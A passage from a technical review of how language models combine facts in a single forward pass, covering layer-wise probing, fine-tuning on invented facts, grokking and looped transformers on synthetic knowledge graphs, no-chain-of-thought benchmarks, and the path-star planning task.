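Models may answer some multi-step questions without an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate steps in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in earlier layers than the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even in correct answers. Direct answers, with no visible intermediate step, were more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's vector gives roughly the answer's vector.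 A direct answer is like an extra edge in the memorized graph from the film to the year. Tasks with a visible intermediate step were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which route the model took.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most evidence that models take the hops in order comes from two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. They looked for the first bridge entity at the end of the question's starting entity, and for the answer at the question's last word. For questions that the models answered correctly, the table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes first detected each entity.

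| Model | Entity | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | First bridge entity | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| | Answer | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | First bridge entity | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| | Answer | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which is hard to reconcile with a strict hop-by-hop procedure. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as the number of hops grows. The averages for GPT-J support this less well, since its answers to four-hop questions appeared well after the first bridge entity, but that result comes from only 42 questions.

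Liu and colleagues propose that early layers call up many facts loosely associated with the words of the question, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For example, a question about a national capital could call up several likely capitals before the model has identified the country. But an early candidate doesn't necessarily affect the final answer. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words of the question harmed answers more than disrupting the starting entity did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disrupting the last words had much less effect than disrupting the starting entity.

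Some of the early answers may also come from shortcuts. The models had to know each fact behind the questions in the table, but they may not have combined those facts to answer. The inversion also doesn't contradict the Dallas experiment, because a model may have "Austin" among its early candidates and still need "Texas" to choose it.

### Teaching models invented facts

If researchers invent the facts, a model's existing training text can't contain the answer to a two-hop question about them. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on facts about fictional couples. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. To teach the models to answer two-hop questions, the training data for 450 couples also included the question of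 where the first person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. The researchers then tested the models on the same question about 243 other couples.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities were available assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other test answers.

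Hopping too late can't fully explain this result. If each fact ended up in a random layer, the first would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. In another version, they rewarded it for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

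Under easier conditions, the Llama model answered some two-hop questions without written steps. It did so when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when the prompt listed them among ten unrelated sets of facts, and when only the first fact was invented. In the last case, for example, the model learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and then had to give Scala's creator or release year. It recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. That is just under a third of the rate expected if it had always combined the facts it could recall. No shortcut could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so this result is some of the clearest evidence that a model can combine two facts in one forward pass.

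Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails to combine fully invented facts because the bridge entity has two roles. The model learns to produce the word "Hay" when it learns whom Russ married, but to read it when it learns where Hay was born. To answer the two-hop question, the model must use the result of the first lookup directly as the input to the second, and the internal representations may not match. If the model writes "Hay" down, the word becomes ordinary input and the mismatch disappears. They don't explain why the same problem doesn't prevent success with Scala.

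### Exposure during pretraining

Scala appears in many documents, probably in both roles, whereas Hay appears only in a few kinds of sentence. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such exposure matters. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy from their own group. For one group, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the other, it included only biographies. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

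For the exposed group, accuracy on two-hop questions depended heavily on the form of the two-hop statements. It stayed at 2 percent when the statements named the friend as well as the birthday. Leaving out the friend's name raised it to 54 percent, or to 71 percent with triples in place of sentences. The best mixture reached 76 percent. For the unexposed group, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent with all nine versions of the training text, although with many versions the models knew most of the single facts.

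The models may have reached 76 percent while doing little combining of facts. The pretraining text included statements about the people in the test that gave a friend's birthday without the friend's name, and the models could have learned a direct link from the person to the date from these. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general method. Three-hop accuracy was about 1 percent even for the exposed group, which is consistent with this conclusion.

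They call exposure a necessary condition for combining facts in a single pass. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a counterexample if the condition applies to the person at the start of the question, since the model had seen only one fact about her. The condition could still hold for the bridge entity, because Scala was familiar. The biographies can't be used to distinguish the two possibilities, because an unexposed person's friend was always unexposed too. The experiment used models with at most 774 million parameters and only two relations between people, so it is weak evidence about much larger models trained on ordinary text.

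### How many hops recent models can take

Questions that combine real facts leave less room for shortcuts if the facts are unrelated. A test from January 2026 connects such facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model has to recall the age before it can identify the element, and few texts are likely to mention the two together. There are many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5 percent. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common that it is practically another name for Andrew Johnson. These are the percentages of correct answers without a chain of thought.

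| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) placed after the question in the prompt. Without them, Gemini's scores were 46 and 18 percent. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, without adding information or layers. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

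Gemini's scores without a chain of thought are uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test supplied the beginning of the model's reply to make it answer immediately, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The scores are too high if the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, but this unusual way of prompting may also have made its answers worse.

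Accuracy depends more on whether the steps must happen in order than on how many facts the model needs. To add someone's age at death to an element's atomic number, a model needs two facts, but it can recall them at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89 percent of such sums correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 86 percent. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which a model can't look up until it has finished the addition, their scores fell to 36 and 7 percent.

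Models also did far better in a version of the test where the prompt supplied the facts in a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. Its layers therefore allow at least three lookups in sequence. Its difficulty with the original questions must lie largely in recalling facts from its weights, although matching entries in a table is also a simpler operation.

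Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went considerably further. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani compared it with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any response. The answer to four of the prompts is a chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after that inventor, and the prompts differ in how they identify the city.

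| Description of the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Each row adds a hop. In the last row, the model must also recall that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra almost certainly knows this, so the drop from 62 to 20 percent suggests a limit on the number of steps, not a gap in its knowledge. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer.

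Subramani made up many of the questions for this comparison, so those combinations of facts are unlikely to be in Astra's training data. If large models do need exposure during pretraining, it may be enough for the individual entities and relations to appear there.

It isn't clear why Astra is so much better. Subramani hypothesizes that it is a looped transformer. Such a model runs the same layers several times, so it could return to facts stored in early layers, much as in the experiment by Biran and colleagues. In a newsletter article about the model, Raschka treats this architecture as a rumour.

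*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports similar progress on a broader set of 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them and did much better than earlier models on tasks with dependent steps, including multi-hop lookups. The post estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. However, how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many hops it requires. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the multi-hop questions that Astra often gets wrong.

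## Small transformers trained on artificial knowledge graphs

Researchers can invent a knowledge graph, train a small transformer on it from scratch, and then test the model on two-hop questions that combine facts in ways it has never seen. This rules out memorized answers.

Most later work builds on an experiment that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Their graph has 2,000 entities with 20 outgoing edges each. Each of the 40,000 edges is an atomic fact, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, born in, 1964), but with meaningless tokens in place of the names. Two atomic facts that share a bridge entity give an inferred fact, here that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The input is "Barack, wife, born in", and the model must output "1964" in one forward pass.

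Training includes all the atomic facts, but 5 percent of them, the isolated facts, appear only on their own. The other 38,000, the combined facts, also appear in two-hop examples. The ratio φ is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of combined facts. With φ = 7.2, training includes 273,600 inferred facts, about 38 percent of those that can be derived from the combined facts.

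### Success long after memorization

After about 14,000 updates, the model answered over 99 percent of the training examples correctly but had never scored above 9.2 percent on new combinations of the combined facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many updates, accuracy on the new combinations was almost perfect. Researchers call such a late jump in test accuracy grokking. The model still scored zero on combinations of isolated facts after 2 million updates.

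The jump came sooner when the ratio was higher. With φ = 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, although by then training covered about 95 percent of all possible combinations. Enlarging the graph at a fixed ratio did not make the jump come sooner.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to store. When φ is 7.2, a model that memorizes everything must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 inferred facts, while a model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 items. A higher ratio increases the amount a model must memorize but hardly changes the amount it must store to combine facts. Training applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking happen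 earlier.

### Why the second fact needs another copy

To find out how the trained model combines facts, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal vector at a time with the vector from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In their eight-layer model, the work divides at layer 5:

```
Layers 1–5, at "wife":     Barack + wife → Michelle
Layers 1–5, at "born in":  keep "born in" for later
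Layers 6–8, at "born in":  Michelle + born in → 1964
```

Before grokking, the vector at "wife" already contained Michelle, but replacing that vector had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, so the second hop developed later than the first.

Layers 1 to 5 can answer the simple question of when Michelle was born. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Michelle only by the end of layer 5, so it needs another copy of her birth year in layers 6 to 8. Training creates that copy only if the fact serves as the second hop in some training example, which an isolated fact never does. The model therefore stores an isolated fact only in layers too early for the second hop, much as Biran and colleagues proposed for pretrained models.

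Comparing two entities also takes two facts, but it doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, the model learned attributes such as age for 1,000 entities and had to tell which of two was younger. It again succeeded only after grokking, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so layers 1 to 5 retrieve both ages at the same time and the later layers only compare them, which means each fact has to be stored only once. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro did far better at adding two recalled numbers than at using their sum for another lookup.

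Wang and colleagues then made the comparison harder by leaving the isolated ages out of training. The model had to infer who was younger from comparisons with other entities, which required finding two suitable intermediates among hundreds of facts. It scored 99.3 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both current in 2024, were given the facts in the prompt and scored at most 37.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

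### Which of the two facts must appear in combinations

That study's tests on isolated facts used two of them at once. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) also paired isolated facts with combined ones. Their model eventually learned to handle these pairs when the isolated fact came first, but never when it came second. In a further test, they removed certain facts from the second position of every two-hop example. The model then failed whenever it needed one of these facts second, even though it could still use them first.

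In these small models at least, the exposure has to involve the second fact. This helps to answer a question that the biographies used by Karmim and colleagues left open, because in them an unexposed person's friend was always unexposed too. The Scala experiment by Balesni and colleagues is consistent with this result, since only its first fact was invented.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry and examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. By the middle of the model, the vector at "born in" already represents 1964, so the upper layers only turn it into an output token. A linear formula reproduced this step almost perfectly, but it fitted much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers must combine the vector for Michelle with "born in".

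To test this account, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, which they supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens. The model became much better at using those facts in the second hop, even though it saw no new two-hop examples. This result also supports the storage explanation, because the training gives the upper layers the missing facts in a form they can use.

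### Using the same layers again

If the model fails because its later layers lack a copy of the isolated facts, giving both halves of the model the same weights should fix the problem. Wang and colleagues tested this by sharing weights between layers 1 to 4 and layers 5 to 8. The model began to combine facts it had seen only in isolation during training, though much later than facts it had seen combined.

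Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more thoroughly with looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers. With R loops, the model computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

where h⁽ʳ⁾ holds the vectors after r loops and f is the repeated stack, here of four layers. The first loop can find Michelle, and the second can look up her birth year in the same weights that answer the single-fact question.

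On a graph the same size as the 2024 one, the model with R = 1, an ordinary four-layer transformer, failed completely at combining isolated facts. The model with two loops learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and the model with four loops after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-loop model, never succeeded. The looped models first memorized, then learned to combine familiar facts, and finally isolated ones.

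Zhang and colleagues also trained a looped model, which runs four layers twice. They tested it on invented tokens and on English text about real facts from Wikidata.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, invented tokens | Looped, invented tokens (%) | Looped, English text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Near perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves late | 97 | 98 |
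| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84 | 66 |

Looping helped most in the last two rows, as the storage explanation predicts. The remaining errors suggest that sharing weights doesn't fully solve the problem.

### When the next loop can't use the bridge entity

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test with two separate graphs of 500 entities each. Training includes two-hop examples from one graph and only single facts from the other. A looped transformer scored 71.1 percent on new combinations of facts in the first graph and 8.3 percent in the second.

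The first loop had found the right bridge entity in both graphs, with a probability of almost 1. But the vector that carried it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, the vector that represents the entity in the input. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1. The second loop therefore received the entity in a different form from the one the model had learned to use when looking up facts.

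Fu and colleagues corrected this without further training. Between the loops, they changed the bridge entity's vector x to

(1 − α)x + αe,

where e is the rescaled embedding of the entity that the model considered most likely. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. With α near 0.5, it approached 100 percent on both graphs. The correction works much like writing the bridge entity down and reading it again, so it supports the suspicion of Balesni and colleagues that models produce and read an entity in different forms.

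Ye and colleagues had already found that a model may be unable to use a bridge entity even when that entity is readable. In their model, the bridge entity was readable 92 percent of the time for combined facts before the model could answer any new combinations. The model learned to answer them later, as its vectors for the same entity in different questions grew more alike.

The DiscoLoop architecture adds a similar correction after every loop except the last, and its accuracy was near perfect on both graphs. It scored around 95 percent on an English version of the second graph. The benefit for ordinary language modelling was small. In models with 440 million parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 50.5.

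It isn't certain why simple looping worked so much better for Kohli and colleagues. Only 5 percent of their atomic facts were isolated, compared with half in the two-graph test. But their training data also contained 7.2 inferred facts for every combined fact, compared with only two in the two-graph test, and a low ratio slows learning even in ordinary transformers.

Changes to the training data can also align the two forms of an entity. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a transformer can combine two facts only if training includes extra examples called identity bridges, which align the representations it must connect. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a graph with 20 relations to test identity bridges that map each entity to itself, but accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at zero when training included no two-hop examples.

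Their main experiment, which used an ordinary transformer without loops, was more successful. They showed the model every atomic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that "Michelle, born in" occupied the same positions as "wife, born in" in a two-hop question. On a graph of 200 entities, the model eventually answered every test question about isolated facts correctly. It failed unless facts that it had learned to combine also appeared in the new format, alongside the isolated ones.

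The original failure is therefore not a fixed limit of ordinary transformers. However, on the full graph of 2,000 entities, learning was slower and still incomplete when training ended. Ordinary text has no fixed position for a second hop, so this remedy would be hard to apply there.

### The cost of each extra hop

Models need far more training examples to answer questions with more hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on a graph of 500 entities and 20 relations. The graph has five levels of 100 entities each, and every edge leads to the next level. All questions start at the lowest level, so there are 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions with k hops. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tested that gave more than 80 percent accuracy on new questions. For two hops, they tested only one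 training set size.

| Hops | Questions needed | Share of all possible questions (%) | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 | 100,000 |

With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was 6.3 percent. Accuracy was low mainly because of the number of possible relation sequences, not the number of facts in each chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

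The last column refers to a curriculum in which the model first learns two-hop questions and then gets longer ones in stages. The counts in that column leave out these easier questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. The curriculum let the model develop the first lookup in its early layers and add later lookups on top.

In the trained four-hop model, successive bridge entities affected the answer at successively deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must satisfy

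L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per stored value, d the length of each vector and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound demands a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. It shows how the requirement grows but says little about models of practical size. For a graph listed in the prompt, some theorems show that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the distance.

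### More hops than in training

A looped transformer can gain effective depth after training by running more loops. Kohli and colleagues tested this on a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations, using a curriculum that added a hop whenever accuracy on new questions reached 95 percent. A model trained with six loops learned up to 13 hops and reached 17 with more loops at test time. One trained with eight loops learned up to 16 hops and reached 24. Without extra loops, the models did poorly beyond the lengths they had learned, and extra loops helped only models trained with more than four loops.

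They also varied the number of loops at random during training, between two and eight. This model needed over 1.3 million updates to learn to answer questions of up to four hops, but then reached 19 hops with few additional updates. This rapid progress after a slow start suggests that it had learned a general rule for taking another hop.

Some apparent successes relied on shortcuts. On an earlier version of the graph, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. Kohli and colleagues replaced internal vectors one at a time and found that only the last few relations affected the answer. Edges with the same label could lead from different entities to the same one, so paths from many starting points merged, and the end of the relation sequence nearly determined the answer. In the final version, each relation links every entity to its own distinct target, so paths that follow the same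 relations from different entities never merge.

As the loops continue, the model's preference for the right answer rises to a peak and then declines, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak is lower for longer questions, so fewer unnecessary loops are enough to do harm. On questions longer than those in training, the model trained with varying numbers of loops did not improve further beyond 15 loops.

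The experiments also used tiny models and gave every entity its own token, so they can't establish whether looping explains the progress of a model like GPT-6 Astra. Even at this scale, the results depended on how the model was initialized. In the main experiments, it was initialized so that each loop at first left its input unchanged. With a standard initialization, five runs of the same model differed only in their random starting weights, yet some could answer longer questions with extra loops, while others gained nothing or got worse.

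## Why next-token training fails on a simple star-shaped graph

The small transformers trained on invented knowledge graphs often failed because they had stored a fact where they couldn't use it for the second hop. A model can also fail when the prompt lists the whole graph, so it has nothing to recall. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task that shows this and argued that next-token training itself causes the failure.

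### The path-star task

Their graph is shaped like a star. From a central node, d arms lead outward, and each arm has l nodes including the centre, so the graph has d(l − 1) + 1 nodes. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write out that arm from the centre to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with d = 3 and l = 4:

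```
Edges:   4→5  2→7  9→1  4→8  10→6  4→9  1→3  8→2  5→10
Task:    from 4 to 7
Answer:  4  8  2  7
```

Only the first step is hard. Node 4 leads to 8, 5 and 9, and a breadth-first search needs three rounds to find that 8 is right, so the lookahead is 3. After that, each node has a single outgoing edge. Working backwards from 7 requires no choice, because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2 and only 4 leads to 8.

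Each problem has new random labels, but all the graphs in one experiment have the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain a failure.

### How the training signal disappears

Next-token training gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every position. If G is the prompt, the loss for the example is

−log P(8 | G, 4) − log P(2 | G, 4, 8) − log P(7 | G, 4, 8, 2),

leaving out the centre, which the model can copy from the prompt. To predict 2, the model only has to find the edge that starts at 8. To predict 7, it only has to find the edge that starts at 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this local lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

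Models learn the lookup quickly. The last two terms then fall to almost zero and provide little training signal about how the arm connects to the goal, which leaves only the first term. A model that can neither solve the task nor memorize individual graphs minimizes this term by giving each of the three neighbours a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. When it generates its own answer, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so its accuracy is 1/d.

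The model could have learned the solution in stages from the lost terms, since 2 and 8 are the intermediate results of tracing the arm back from 7. Without them, it has to learn the whole trace from one token. If each of the l steps in the trace could be any of C simple operations, there are Cˡ possible procedures. A procedure with one wrong operation usually gives a wrong answer, so a nearly correct procedure usually scores no better than a useless one. With ten operations and four steps, the model would have to find one procedure among 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this argument is weaker if the model is already inclined to repeat the same operation at every step. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove that once a model has perfected the lookup, the remaining problem is at least as hard as parity, which is the problem of deciding whether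 a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is notoriously hard to learn with the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 training graphs of each shape. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and trained other models from scratch, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The last two columns show results for two of the remedies discussed below. All figures are the percentage of paths that were completely correct.

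| Arms, nodes per arm | Guessing an arm | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, reversed path | GPT-2 Large, no correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2, 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10, 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, except on the graphs with 20 arms. When they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, its accuracy was no better than chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the lookup prevents the model from using the other nodes to help learn it.

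### A different problem from accumulating errors

A more familiar criticism of language models is that small errors build up as they write. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that all L tokens are right is (1 − ε)ᴸ. With ε = 0.01 and L = 200, that is 13 percent. This criticism assumes that training produced an accurate next-token predictor and that the problem arises during generation.

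On the star, the models were already inaccurate at their first choice of node. Given the correct first node, they made few errors even on paths of length 40. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that a program that detects mistakes and backtracks could repair accumulated errors, but not this failure. Such a program could solve a star by trying every arm, but it would then be doing the search in place of the model, and in a graph with many junctions the number of attempts would multiply at each one.

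### Teaching the model to work backwards

The simplest remedy is to train the model to write the path in reverse, as 7, 2, 8, 4. Local lookup then solves the whole task, and accuracy is nearly perfect. But someone has to know in advance that the problem is easy in reverse. If the answer must run forwards, the model can first write the reversed path as a chain of thought. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes how a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can do this on trees, switching direction when it reaches the root.

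Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the answer in the model's training input with copies of one meaningless token, so the model had to work out the whole arm from the prompt. It became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests that it learned to trace back from the goal. But GPT-2 Large failed on arms of 20 nodes, and a small transformer trained from scratch succeeded only on the smallest star.

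Multi-token prediction keeps the correct prefix but adds outputs that predict tokens further ahead. At node 4, the second output has to predict 2 before the model has seen 8, so looking up an edge from the previous node is no longer enough. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares attention patterns on a star with two arms of three nodes. A model trained to predict two tokens focused its first layer on the goal when choosing the middle node, while a model with ordinary next-token training did not.

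Predicting the exact token several places ahead can be too hard to be useful. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, instead have the model rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token that first appears k places ahead gets the score W − k, where W is the size of the window. The extra loss at each position is

−Σ softmax(y) · log softmax(ŷ),

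where y holds these scores, ŷ holds the model's own scores and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At node 4, with W = 4, the nodes 8, 2 and 7 score 3, 2 and 1. After the softmax, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and every other token has a weight of zero. Even at the first step, then, the model learns which nodes belong to the right arm. The method adds a single output layer, which the researchers remove after training.

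They compared it with multi-token prediction on four stars. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Training | 3 arms of 3 nodes | 3 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 3 | 5 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

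A score of 0.1 percent is far below the 20 percent that guessing would give, so those models hadn't even learned to follow an arm. DeepSeek's version gives each additional output the correct tokens that come before its target. This may make local lookup possible again, which would explain why it did worse on three arms of five nodes. Next-token training failed even on arms of three nodes, where the answer is the node before the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected models to learn such short arms easily.

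The Belief State Transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and another that reads the end backwards. It uses both encodings to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end, and it trains on every choice of beginning and end. If the beginning stops at 4 and the end is 7, the model must predict 8 and 2. Predicting 2 requires looking up the node before 7, and the forward encoder has to preserve the information needed to do that. During generation the end is left empty, so it gives the model no information about the answer. Hu and colleagues report that the model solved stars with two arms of 5 nodes, five arms of 5 and two arms of 20. When they removed either the backward encoder or the backward prediction, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

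### The direction that diffusion models exploit

A discrete diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens in a sequence. To generate an answer, it starts with every position hidden and can fill them in any order, not just from left to right. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, compared such models with next-token models of the same size.

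The diffusion models filled in the arm from the goal back to the centre. This order is easier because going forwards requires a choice among d arms, while going backwards requires only one lookup at a time. The diffusion models also needed far fewer training examples than next-token models, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. The gap disappeared when both kinds of model had to write the path in reverse, when both had to predict only the first node, and when the prompt gave both of them that node. The advantage therefore came from the order of writing, and Trainin and colleagues say that the diffusion models found a shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

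Diffusion models could adapt this shortcut to another graph, which had a junction near each end. The prompt also named a node in the middle of the path, and a diffusion model began there and worked outwards. This graph still had an easy starting point, so it is unclear whether diffusion models would have any advantage without one. They also became less accurate when they filled in more positions at once. On a star with two arms of 20 nodes, filling in four positions at a time instead of one lowered the average accuracy per node from almost 100 to 76 percent.

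The next-token models in this study also learned most of the stars, contrary to the original result. Trainin and colleagues gave them up to 50 million different examples and trained them to predict the edge list as well as the answer. Models trained on the same number of examples, but not to predict the edge list, failed. The successful models improved in two jumps. The first came when the diffusion models also improved, probably because both were learning single lookups, and the second came after a long plateau.

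### Is planning really the difficulty?

Other small changes let ordinary next-token training succeed. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. The models learned small stars if he hid some of the correct nodes during training, varied the arm lengths, or let the goal be any node on the arm instead of only the last. He thinks these changes all give the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes 8 or 2, the model can learn to trace back one edge, then two, then three. The curriculum that helped small GPT-2 models learn four-hop questions worked in a similar way.

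Hu and colleagues had also tried using intermediate nodes as goals, without success. Frydenlund attributes the difference in results to other features of the original setup, such as a fixed set of training graphs. When he restored those features, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

He also made models write out the first and last node of every arm before answering. They could identify the first nodes but usually couldn't match them to the right ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires no choice, since each arm has only one end. Frydenlund therefore argues that reconstructing an arm is the hard part, not planning. The backward solution only involves following a known path for several hops without writing them down, even though the star looks like a test of searching for an unknown one.

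The order of the edges adds to the difficulty. A transformer that reads from left to right can't use a later edge when it processes an earlier one, so a shuffled list forces it to join the pieces of an arm in many different orders. In his earlier experiments, Frydenlund found that models always learned the task when the question came first and the prompt listed each arm in one piece, but never when the edges were shuffled. But the unshuffled version has its own shortcut, because the first node is always the same number of positions before the goal. Mixing the edges of different arms while keeping each arm's edges in order removes this shortcut, and in the later study, models still learned small stars with this ordering.

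### Success when the graph is in the weights

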